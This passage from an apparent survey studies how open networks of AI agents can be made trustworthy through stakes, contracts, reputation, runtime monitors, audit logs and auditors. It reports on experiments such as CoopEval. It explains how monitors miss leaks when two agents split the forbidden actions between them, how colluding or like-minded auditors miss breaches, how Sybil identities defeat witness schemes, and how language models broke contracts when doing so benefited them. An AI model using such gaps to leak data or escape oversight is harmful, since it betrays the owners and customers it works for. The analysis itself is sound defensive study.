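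A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are much harder to use in this way. A company that runs its model on its own servers usually lets customers query the model without seeing the weights. Even if the retailer could see them, they contain no readable rule about what the model does with a customer file, so they offer little basis for proving how it will behave. Requiring identical weights would fail as soon as one owner retrained its model slightly, and two agents with the same weights can still behave differently if their prompts or tools differ. The retailer would also need an attestation that the weights it had inspected were the ones in use.

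An agent can also run the other agent in a simulation, which does not require understanding its weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises research on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make the parties worse off by enabling new threats. For the cleaning job, it may be better to show the retailer a short program that runs around the model. The retailer can read the code of a monitor that refuses all outgoing connections, and the monitor limits the agent whatever its weights contain.

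Transparency may also make collusion easier. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. They treat that cooperation as a model of collusion. If an auditor and the agent it inspects can predict each other well, they may find it easier to agree to cover up a fault.

### How large a stake must be

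The retailer usually cannot read the other agent's intentions in its code, so the retailer may ask for a deposit of size S. Let g be what the cleaning agent's owner gains from a breach, p the probability that the agent loses the deposit if it commits a breach, and f the probability that an honest agent loses the deposit through a false accusation.

An honest agent expects to lose fS. An agent that commits the breach expects g − pS. Honesty pays at least as well when −fS ≥ g − pS, which gives

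S ≥ g / (p − f).

Suppose the file would sell for 100, and the judge catches one breach in five but wrongly condemns one honest agent in fifty. The stake must then be at least 100/(0.2 − 0.02), or about 556. An honest agent expects to lose about 11 of that through false accusations, more than a tenth of the price of the job. A seller with a thin profit margin would do better to stay out of the market.

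Sharma's deposit of 10 is far too small. Even if detection were certain and false accusations never happened, an owner could forfeit the 10 and keep the 100. If the retailer discovered the sale early enough to withhold the price as well, the owner would have 110 at risk, and p would still have to exceed f by about 0.91.

The formula assumes that the owner keeps the proceeds after getting caught, which is realistic for a stolen file. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply-chain records, also considers cases where detection reverses the gain. In those cases, with the numbers above, the required stake would fall from 556 to about 444. The paper recommends the cautious assumption, that the owner keeps the gain, when nobody can claw the money back.

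If p is no greater than f, the judge condemns honest agents at least as often as dishonest ones, so no stake deters the breach and a larger deposit only increases what honest agents lose. This problem applies to the confidentiality clause when the judge has only the finished file. The retailer then needs better evidence, for instance from an attested monitor, before a deposit can protect the data.

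*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) derives the same condition for services that feed outside measurements to other programs. In its example, the false-alarm rate is 5%. The test detects the smallest manipulation 7.7% of the time, which requires a stake of 36.8 times the gain, and the largest 29.4% of the time, which requires 4.1 times the gain. When all the sensors are alike, the test catches manipulation no more often than it raises false alarms, so no finite stake is enough. Auditors that share a language model may have a similar weakness.

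A single value of p can also mislead, because an owner can choose among different breaches. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, lists a separate detection probability for each kind of attack at each level of checking. An agent that manipulates timing has almost no chance of being caught at the lowest level, but a 0.67 chance once the system checks for missed deadlines. The design averages over the expected attacks, which could set the stake too low, since a malicious owner would choose the attack that is hardest to detect. Suppose two breaches each gain 100, with detection probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and f is 0.02. Using the average detection probability gives a stake of about 303, but deterring the breach that is harder to detect requires 1,250. Bribing an auditor has a similar effect, because it lowers p without changing the stake.

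### What a contract leaves out

All these calculations assume that the contract defines a breach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on decades of work in law and economics to argue that no contract covers everything that matters. The parties cannot foresee every situation, and writing down the ones they do foresee takes time. Some terms are useless because no court could verify whether they were met. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal valuable information.

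Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to the goals that designers give AI systems. In one example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward counts only boxes. A person whose contract also mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase. Similarly, a contract for cleaning the customer file may require the agent to merge duplicates and correct addresses, but not mention that one customer has a court order keeping her new address secret.

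Adding more tests and larger penalties can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are not. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. The best contract may therefore use weaker incentives for the measurable tasks than it could. In the cleaning job, a high bonus for each duplicate removed would encourage the agent to merge customers who merely share a name.

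People rely on incomplete contracts all the time because courts and social norms supply the missing terms, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not conclude that contracts are futile. A worker hired to carry boxes, for example, knows she could lose money or her job if she breaks a vase along the way. They conjecture that AI systems will likewise need to consult norms outside their stated goals. An open network has no shared court to supply those norms, so the parties would have to name a judge who can.

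Language models may be able to fill some of the gaps. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers removed negotiated terms from real contracts, and language models recovered them from the remaining text nearly nine times in ten. The article concludes that true gaps are rarer than legal scholars have supposed. This is encouraging for the use of AI judges to interpret unclear clauses. But the parties had thought of the removed terms and written them down, so those terms may be easier to predict than ones nobody considered. Inferring that a contract implies confidentiality also does not help a judge find out whether an agent leaked a file. The parties cannot count on their agents to draft well, or to behave well without enforcement, since language models in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) left out contingencies and broke contracts when doing so benefited them.

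The parties could instead agree to renegotiate when something unexpected happens. This is flexible, but it gives power to whoever is harder to replace. A cleaning agent with a half-finished file two hours before the deadline could demand a higher price. Economists' work on property rights suggests giving control to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most. If the main worry is what happens to the data, the retailer should own the machine and let the cleaning agent work there, so that the retailer still makes the decisions the contract does not cover.

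### Reputation that an agent can abandon

The prospect of losing future business can deter an agent from misconduct that its contract does not cover, if customers notice the misconduct. But in an open network, an owner can abandon an identity with a damaged reputation and start again under a new one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*, with blockchain agent markets such as ERC-8004 in mind.

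In their model, an agent's reputation has a level, which reflects how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which reflects how much evidence supports them. An increase in either brings in more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or cheats by taking a large share of the money customers entrusted to it. If it works honestly, it also decides how much effort to spend on quality, which costs money now but improves later ratings. If it cheats, it may lose a stake, pay to re-enter the market and continue with a worse reputation.

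A good reputation has two opposite effects on the decision. It gives the agent more future income to lose, but it also means that customers entrust more money to it, so there is more to steal. Gatta and colleagues find the balance between these effects for markets where reputations change very slowly. Let x be the share of the money that a cheat can take, r the fee rate, and β the value today of one unit of income in the next period. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

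x > r / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee forever. In the paper's main numerical setting, x is 0.7 and r is 0.06. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6, which is less than x, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. If β is 0.95, they are worth 1.2, which is more than x, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. The condition shows why a retailer should be careful about trusting an agent with a very large job simply because it has excellent reviews. Whether cheating is profitable at any given moment also depends on the cost of starting again.

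Whether cheating is profitable also depends on what happens to the agent afterwards. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must restart under a new identity with one that keeps its old identity and a lower rating. In their simulations, cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent must restart, because it loses its whole track record. A forced restart is therefore an effective punishment if customers give newcomers little business and trust takes a long time to build. The punishment is weaker if the owner can quickly buy an established identity, which ERC-8004's transferable tokens allow, or inflate the new one's rating with fake reviews. The model leaves out such manipulation of ratings.

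Stakes reduce the temptation to cheat in most of the simulations. With β at 0.9 and slowly changing reputations, a large enough stake removes every situation in which cheating is profitable. But locking up money has a cost, because the owner could have lent or invested it. When that cost is high, a larger stake can make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to cheat, although under the model's assumptions it never turns an honest agent into a cheat. Gatta and colleagues also prove that a larger stake never increases the effort that always-honest agents put into quality, and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and deposits in assets that earn interest or have few other uses.

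These results come from equations with chosen parameters, and nobody has yet fitted the model to a real market. The model also assumes that an agent that cheats always loses its stake and damages its reputation. That is reasonable when an agent disappears with a customer's payment, but not when its owner secretly sells a copy of a file.

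## Theory of what monitors and auditors can establish

A stake deters an owner from selling the customer file only if someone can detect the sale. A monitor could prevent the sale by keeping the file on the machine, and an auditor might discover it afterwards. In the 2000s, computer scientists worked out much of what monitors and auditors of ordinary programs can do. Many of these results also apply to AI agents, because the results depend on what a monitor or auditor can observe, not on what produces the actions.

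### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program one step at a time and can intervene only by stopping it, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. Such a monitor decides whether to stop the program based on what it has done so far and what it is about to do, without information about what it will do later or would have done with different data.

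Schneider represents the monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. One of his examples needs only two states and is almost the same as the cleaning job's confidentiality rule, that the agent may not send anything out after reading the file.

```
start --> [ file not read ] -- reads the file --> [ file read ] -- sends data out --> STOP
          any other action:                       any other action:
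          stay in this state                      stay in this state
```

Before the agent reads the customer file, it may do anything, including download a public list of postcodes. After it reads the file, it can still merge duplicates, correct addresses and save the result, but the monitor stops it from sending data outside. This causes fewer false blocks than a ban on all outgoing connections, because the agent can download the postcodes first.

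The rule is a safety property, meaning it requires that "nothing bad ever happens". If a run of the program breaks such a property, it does so by some point in the run, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the breach. Formally, let P(σ) mean that a run σ obeys the rule. Then P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′. The rule fits this definition because the agent cannot unsend the file.

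Schneider proves that a monitor that can only stop programs can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide after a finite number of steps, and it has to keep the run acceptable at every step because the program might end there. If a rule allows a program to correct a breach later, the monitor must either stop the program at once, which wrongly blocks programs that would have corrected the breach, or let it continue and risk that the breach is never corrected.

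The retailer also wants its cleaned file back. This is a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run could still satisfy it, so the monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken it. In Schneider's example from online commerce, an automaton can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because nothing the seller does later can undo a missed deadline. The monitor still cannot enforce it, since halting the agent does not keep the deadline from passing. Contracts handle this better. In Sharma's PACT, for example, the facilitator refunds the buyer when the deadline passes.

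Full confidentiality is harder still. The retailer wants outsiders to learn nothing about its customers, but whether a message reveals anything depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different. If the agent reports "done" after 61 seconds, the extra second might be chance or a prearranged signal about one customer. A monitor sees only one run, so it cannot make the comparison. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything.

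The stricter rule would also block a required message. Under PACT, the cleaning agent must submit a signed delivery record after it has read the file, and the two-state automaton would block that submission. The retailer could exempt messages to the facilitator, but the agent could then hide customer data in the record. Adding a second monitor with its own rule is easy, since the two together enforce both rules, but the agent is then also subject to the false blocks of both.

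Even a safety property is enforceable only if the monitor can intercept every relevant action and the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. The rule's writer must also list every way of sending data. Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An AI agent might send data in an email, a web request, the name of a file on a shared drive or a prompt to a model hosted elsewhere. If the list omits one, the agent can leak the file through it while the automaton stays in a permitted state.

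### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress or insert individual actions. They require a monitor to be sound, so that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent, so that a program that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

If the monitor has to pass on each permitted action before it sees the next, the extra powers do not let it enforce anything beyond safety properties. Once it has changed a run that looked bad, it cannot restore the original if the run turns out to be good. This result assumes that the program might attempt any sequence of actions. Analysing an ordinary program in advance can sometimes rule out some sequences, which lets the monitor enforce more. Such analysis can rarely rule out sequences for a language-model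 agent, because the agent's next action may depend on any text it reads.

A monitor that can delay actions can enforce far more rules than one that cannot. It can hold back a series of actions until together they satisfy the rule, then release them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples. The monitor withholds the first half of the transaction and lets both halves through only when they match. They prove that, for programs that eventually finish, this method can enforce any property that software can check.

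In the cleaning job, the agent could work on a copy of the file while the monitor held back every change to the retailer's live records until the copy passed the completeness test. If a misaligned agent deleted the customer records it could not repair, and the test detected the deletions, the live records would stay unchanged. The retailer would still not have a clean file, because the monitor cannot do the cleaning itself.

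Some agents run indefinitely, taking one job after another. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that waiting also works for "renewal" properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps returning to compliance. Examples include the rule that a run must consist of complete transactions and the rule that an agent that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The rule that every opened account must eventually be closed does not qualify if the accounts overlap, because there may never be a moment when all of them are closed, and the monitor could wait forever.

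The method also fails when an action needs an answer from outside. To hold back an action, the monitor has to let the agent continue as if it had happened. That works for a change to a file, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, see what the program does with the reply and then decide whether to send the email. The monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. These are serious limits in an open network, where many of an agent's riskiest actions are messages to strangers. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the agent cannot choose its next step until a prompt has left the machine.

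*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies automata to the tool calls of language-model agents. A person writes a rule with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and software converts it into an automaton that checks each call. Suppose the rule requires an agent that copies a file to eventually delete the copy. Once the agent has copied the file, the rule's status is "active", because the agent could still comply. The status changes to "fail" only if the session ends without a deletion. By then there is no call left to block, but the verdict could justify taking the agent's stake.

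Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, checking the finished trace gives the same verdict as checking the agent live, provided the environment behaved as the contract assumed. The retailer could therefore use an automaton to block breaches during the job, then give the same automaton to an auditor.

### Poor work and joint outcomes

The two-state automaton's rule covers only reading and sending, so an agent that reads the file and deletes every third customer would pass. An agent that never starts would also pass. The retailer could turn the contract's completeness test into a rule for the monitor, since a ban on delivering a file with too few customers is also a safety property, but the monitor would then miss the same errors as the test.

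A monitor can also miss a breach because it watches only one of the agents involved. Suppose the cleaning agent hires a second agent to correct the addresses and shares a folder with it. The cleaning agent reads the customer file and puts an extract in the folder, and the second agent emails the extract to an outside address. One monitor records the reading of the file and the other records the email. Neither agent has done both, so each has obeyed the rule and neither monitor reports the leak.

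Schneider recommends separate automata for the parts of a distributed system when everything a rule refers to happens in one part. Here the reading and the sending happen in different places, so someone has to see both. Xiao and colleagues provide a test for whether one agent has read data that another wrote, which would catch the leak if a single monitor covered both agents. In an open network, the second agent's owner would have to agree to that monitoring. Some joint outcomes may involve no forbidden action. For example, if several sellers' agents learn to keep their prices high, each price may be one that an honest seller could have charged.

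### How PeerReview audits a network

Auditors can compare the records of agents that have different owners. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system in which the computers in a network audit each other. In one example, a server with 10 units of storage promises 5 to one client and 8 to another at the same time. Each promise looks fine to the client that receives it, and the clients can discover the fault only by comparing the promises they received.

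In PeerReview, every node keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. As in the ledger that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a chain of hashes reveals any later change. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ, content cₖ and the hash

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The node attaches its latest sequence number and hash, both signed, to each message. The recipient sends back a signed hash that covers its own log entry for the message. Each side then has the other's signature on a log that includes the exchange, so neither can later leave it out. A node also cannot invent a message from an honest partner, because it would need the partner's signature.

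A dishonest server could still keep two logs and show a different one to each client. A few other nodes therefore act as witnesses for each node, and the node's partners forward its signed hashes to them. The witnesses then ask the node for the log entries that connect those hashes. If the node has been keeping two logs, the hashes won't fit into a single chain, and its signatures on them prove that it kept more than one log.

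To check what the node did, each witness then starts a trusted copy of the node's software from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log and compares its outputs with those in the log. If they differ, the log and the signed hash are evidence against the node. Other nodes can repeat the replay themselves instead of trusting the witness, which makes this evidence much stronger than a bad review in a reputation registry.

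If a node does not answer its witnesses, the other nodes treat it as only suspected, since the cause may be a slow connection. It can clear itself by answering, and honest nodes can refuse to deal with it until it does.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, which use "correct" for a node that follows the protocol:

- **Completeness.** If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty node involved in the breach. This may be an accomplice that passed on the effects. Correct nodes will also permanently suspect any node that never acknowledges a correct node's message.
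- **Accuracy.** No correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

PeerReview was also tested on three applications. In a video network with 100 clients, one client received the stream but refused to pass it on. PeerReview exposed it, and the others stopped sending it the video. But the audits took substantial computation and bandwidth. With two witnesses per file server, each server could handle only about a third of its usual load because it also had to replay the work of two others. In an email system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

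PeerReview would not catch the owner secretly selling a customer file to a buyer who keeps quiet, because no correct node would receive a message that reveals the sale. Haeberlen and colleagues consider faults that no correct node can observe to be "of little practical relevance". This is reasonable for storage or video, where a fault that affects no correct node does little damage, but not for the cleaning job, where the people harmed are customers outside the network. Witnesses can also read whatever they audit, so the paper advises keeping private information out of the audited part of the system, which would exclude most of the cleaning job.

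### Replaying a language model

Replay works only if the software is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues found that they could usually remove sources of nondeterminism. For instance, if a program uses random numbers, the node can record the seed, the starting value used to generate them.

Language-model agents are harder to replay because, as Sharma notes, an honest agent may give a different answer the second time. Even with a recorded seed, the witness would need the same model and settings, which a provider may keep private or replace. If the witness treated every difference as proof of a breach, the accuracy guarantee would no longer hold.

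One way around this is to record the model's replies as external inputs and replay only the code around the model. The replay shows that the agent acted on those replies, but not that they were sensible or genuine. An owner could insert a reply that the model never gave, unless the model's provider signed each one. Witnesses in PeerReview similarly can't detect that a weather station has reported a light breeze as a gale, because they have no way to check the weather.

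Auditors could also check the trace against written rules, as Xiao and colleagues do. This does not require the agent to be deterministic, but it detects only breaches that someone has thought to define. For open-ended work, another language model could read the trace and judge it, though Xiao and colleagues note that such verdicts vary between runs and are hard to reproduce. They therefore cannot support PeerReview's guarantee that honest nodes will not be exposed, which depends on anyone being able to repeat a check and get the same answer.

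### Witnesses that may all be the same party

PeerReview also assumes that a node and its witnesses include at least one correct node. For a dishonest agent, this means at least one witness must be honest and working properly. Suppose a share φ of the N nodes is faulty and each node gets ψ witnesses at random. The chance that all of one node's witnesses are faulty is about φ^ψ. To keep the chance that any node in the network has only faulty witnesses at or below P, Haeberlen and colleagues calculate that each node needs

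ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

witnesses, rounded up. In a network of 1,000 nodes of which 10% are faulty, six witnesses per node keep that chance to 0.1%.

The formula needs a limit on the share of faulty nodes, but in an open network an attacker can raise that share by creating Sybil identities. If one owner adds 8,000 identities to this network, 8,100 of the 9,000 nodes are faulty, and each node needs 152 witnesses instead of six. PeerReview therefore requires a naming system that prevents Sybil attacks.

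*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows how difficult it is to verify that identities belong to different parties without a trusted authority. If strangers know each other only through messages, two of them can prove that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a network could make every member solve a hard puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member could solve 50 puzzles and pass as 50 members. If the members take the test at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computers and create as many identities as it likes.

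Having existing members vouch for new ones does not stop an attacker from acquiring many identities. Suppose a newcomer needs 10 members to vouch for it. An attacker that has had 10 identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker that can pass only one test at a time can acquire many identities if members hold their tests at different times. In a network with 1,000 honest members, it can present a new name to each group of 10 and end up with 100 accepted names.

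Douceur concludes that, without an authority, a network can prevent a Sybil attack only if its members have nearly equal resources, they all test one another at the same time, and the number of members who vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number of faulty members. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They are probably less realistic still for AI agents, since an agent's owner can rent more computing power whenever the agent needs it to pass a test.

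Deposits have the same problem, with money in place of computing power. If each identity requires a deposit of 10, an owner with 1,000 to spare can have 100 identities. The deposits make the attack more expensive but do not show that the 100 identities belong to one owner.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. The authority must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks, and must cancel lost and stolen identities. The retailer could avoid certifying the whole network by choosing a few auditors it already knows from outside the network, such as an accounting firm.

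### Why auditors may not bother to check

Independent auditors may still have little reason to do the work. Checking costs money and, if most agents are honest, almost never finds anything. An auditor that approves every file unread will be right nearly as often as one that checks carefully. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. Truebit, a company that builds verification systems, traces it to a 2015 paper on Ethereum by Loi Luu, Truebit founder Jason Teutsch and two colleagues. At that time, Ethereum relied on its participants to check each other's transactions for free, even though checking could slow participants down in the race for their own rewards.

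PeerReview's witnesses are in a similar position, since they replay other nodes' work without pay. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) points out that PeerReview does not withstand selfish nodes and proposes a version designed to do so.

Suppose it costs 5 to check a cleaned file, and one file in 1,000 contains a breach. If auditors earn money only when they find a breach, the reward must exceed 5,000 to make checking worthwhile, which is 50 times the job's price of 100. If the audits succeed and breaches fall to one in 10,000, the reward must exceed 50,000. Otherwise the auditors stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again.

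*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that honesty is the best strategy because someone can profit by challenging any incorrect result. The argument assumes that at least one participant can detect the error at a finite cost. But an auditor has to decide whether to pay that cost before it knows whether the result is wrong, and when errors are rare, the expected reward may not cover the cost.

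Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) argue in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that paying auditors for each check attracts them but gives them no reason to check properly, while paying them only for finding errors gives them no reason to take part unless they expect to find some. Their system, TrueBit, therefore plants errors. The party doing a task prepares a correct and an incorrect answer, and a random draw determines which one it submits. About one task in 1,000 gets the incorrect answer, and an auditor who catches it wins a jackpot, so auditors can earn money from checking even if everyone is honest.

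The scheme has to pay for all the checks that find nothing, and Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. A party that knows its own answer contains a planted error could also defraud the scheme by tipping off an accomplice or claiming the jackpot under a second identity. TrueBit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot and shrinks the total payout as more auditors claim it.

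When an auditor disputes an answer, TrueBit narrows the disagreement to a single step. The two sides compare records of the computation at intervals and find the first interval where they differ. They then divide that interval and repeat. If each round halves the disputed part, narrowing a million steps to one takes about 20 rounds. The network then checks only that step, so settling a dispute takes little computation. Like PeerReview, this method requires the computation to be deterministic.

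The retailer can still plant errors to test its auditors. It might remove ten customers from a properly cleaned file and see whether an auditor notices. In an open network, the auditors would have to trust whoever plants the errors and decides who has found them. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, argue that planted errors are inadequate in decentralised systems because nobody has the authority to judge the verification itself. They propose peer prediction, which scores each auditor's report by comparing it with the others' reports. Nobody then needs to know the right answer, but the method may not expose auditors that all make the same error, since their reports will agree.

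### When auditors make the same errors

Auditors, like layered safeguards, add less protection when they fail on the same cases. Suppose three auditors inspect the cleaned file, and each misses 20% of breaches. All three miss the same breach 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if their errors are identical.

Now suppose the auditors share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. All three then miss

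0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%

of breaches, which is 13 times as many as if they were independent. More generally, if n auditors each miss a share m of breaches and share one judgement a fraction λ of the time, they all miss λm + (1 − λ)mⁿ. Hiring more auditors shrinks only the second term. Even with ten auditors, the share missed would still be just over 10%. Keeping three auditors but reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower it to about 2.7%, so the retailer would gain more from a different kind of auditor than from seven more of the same kind.

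The result also depends on how many auditors must object before the retailer rejects the file. The table assumes that each auditor wrongly objects to 2% of good files, and that they share those errors to the same extent.

| Auditors' errors | Breaches missed if one objection is enough | Good files rejected | Breaches missed if two must object | Good files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
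| Shared half the time | 10.4% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 1.1% |
| Identical | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |

Requiring two objections protects honest agents well if the auditors are independent, but it also makes them miss 13 times as many breaches. The voting rule makes no difference if the auditors' errors are identical.

The retailer can use planted errors to estimate how much its auditors have in common. If two auditors are independent, the second should miss 20% of the planted errors that the first one missed. If they share a judgement half the time, it will miss 60% of them. This test works only if the planted errors resemble real breaches. For example, two auditors might both be good at noticing missing customers but both be fooled by an instruction hidden in a comment field.

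Auditors that use different language models may still share errors, because the models may have learned from similar data. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for using AI in economic theory, in which one AI system proposes proofs and another tries to break them. It acknowledges that a flawed lemma accepted by both would pass undetected. A wrong assumption about which customers count as duplicates could pass undetected in the same way.

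Running the auditors on different models does not help if they all rely on the same incomplete evidence. If the cleaning agent sends the file through a channel that its trace does not record, three auditors that read only the trace will all miss the leak. The retailer would learn more from a separate record of the machine's network traffic than from a fourth auditor.

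## Experiments on contracts between learning agents and language models

In theory, a contract can make honesty the most profitable choice. Experiments can show whether agents find such contracts, accept them and keep them.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Christoffersen and colleagues tested their theorem in 2023 on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn it reward. They used five games, each with two, four and eight agents. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Public Goods game, had a single move. The other three lasted many steps. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow faster when other apples are nearby, so picking too many ruins the crop. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck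 behind slower cars and loses 100 units of reward for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1.

The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and the agents chose only a single number. In Cleanup, this was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of rubbish an agent removed, which the other agents paid in equal shares. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

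Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracting with three alternatives. Under separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. Under gifting, agents could also give each other reward at any step. Under joint control, one program chose every agent's moves to maximise their total reward. Joint control only roughly approximates the best possible outcome, because the number of combined moves grows exponentially with the number of agents and the program may learn to play badly.

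In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting reached the joint optimum with two, four and eight agents, while separate training and gifting did much worse. Standard training with contracts fell short in Cleanup with four and eight agents, probably because the agents settled on which contracts to propose before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore had agents practise under random contracts before learning which to propose and accept. With this method, contracting matched or beat joint control in almost every version of the three longer games.

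There were two exceptions. In Public Goods, the new method did worse than joint control, especially with more agents, although standard training with contracts did not. In Harvest with two agents, separate training did best. The field was so large that the agents rarely got in each other's way, so a contract could do little to help.

These agents needed at least a million practice steps in each game, but a retailer's agent has to agree on terms with a stranger the first time they meet. Language models can attempt this because they can read and respond to a new contract without further training.

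### Comparing contracts with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval, the broadest comparison so far, at ICML 2026. They tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

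For contracts, each model proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions, and the models could then vote for any number of proposals. The winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The models proposed and voted on mediators in the same way, and each player then decided whether to let the winning mediator act for it. With repetition or reputation, the models received a record of the last three rounds. The fuller reputation records also covered the partner's earlier partners.

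The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average, all models equally common | Average after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
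| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. It starts with equal numbers of each model and runs for 1,000 steps. The models don't learn, so the gains come entirely from a change in the mix of models. Under contracts, the models that remain common cooperate almost perfectly with each other. This suggests that competition need not destroy cooperation when a contract is in force. But in an open network, some of the models that spread might profit from undetected cheating, which was impossible in these games.

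### How well the models wrote and used contracts

Most of the proposed contracts were good. In the Public Goods game, 94% made cooperation at least as profitable as defection whatever the other players did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. The Trust Game was harder, with success rates of 83% for Claude's proposals and 50% to 67% for the other models'. Voting made up for much of this because the players needed only one good proposal and usually recognised it.

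GPT-4o handled contracts worst, with an average payoff of 0.45. In other games, Tewolde and colleagues found cases where the model identified the best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". They also tried a Stag Hunt, an easier game in which cooperation is already stable and players only have to coordinate on it. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve this game for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the extra payments confused them.

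Claude averaged only 0.56 under contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". In the Public Goods game it earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 across the four games, more than its share under full cooperation, which is possible because contracts can move money from one player to another. The combined total can therefore be high even when one side gets a bad deal, and a retailer whose agent is too generous may get a clean file but overpay for it.

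### Why the results differ from the theory

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but the averages range from 0.23 to 0.80. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee that players will find the cooperative equilibrium.

Contracts probably did best because a player under a good contract can cooperate without predicting what anyone else will do. Under reputation, a player has to interpret a stranger's history and guess how future strangers will interpret its own. The models handled this badly. In the Public Goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, all the models except the Gemini ones defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, so they started with bad records. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

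Simpler records did better than fuller ones in all four games, although in theory fuller records should help. Most of the gap comes from the Trust Game, and fuller records did better in two of the five Prisoner's Dilemma settings tested. It is therefore too early to conclude that extra information does harm.

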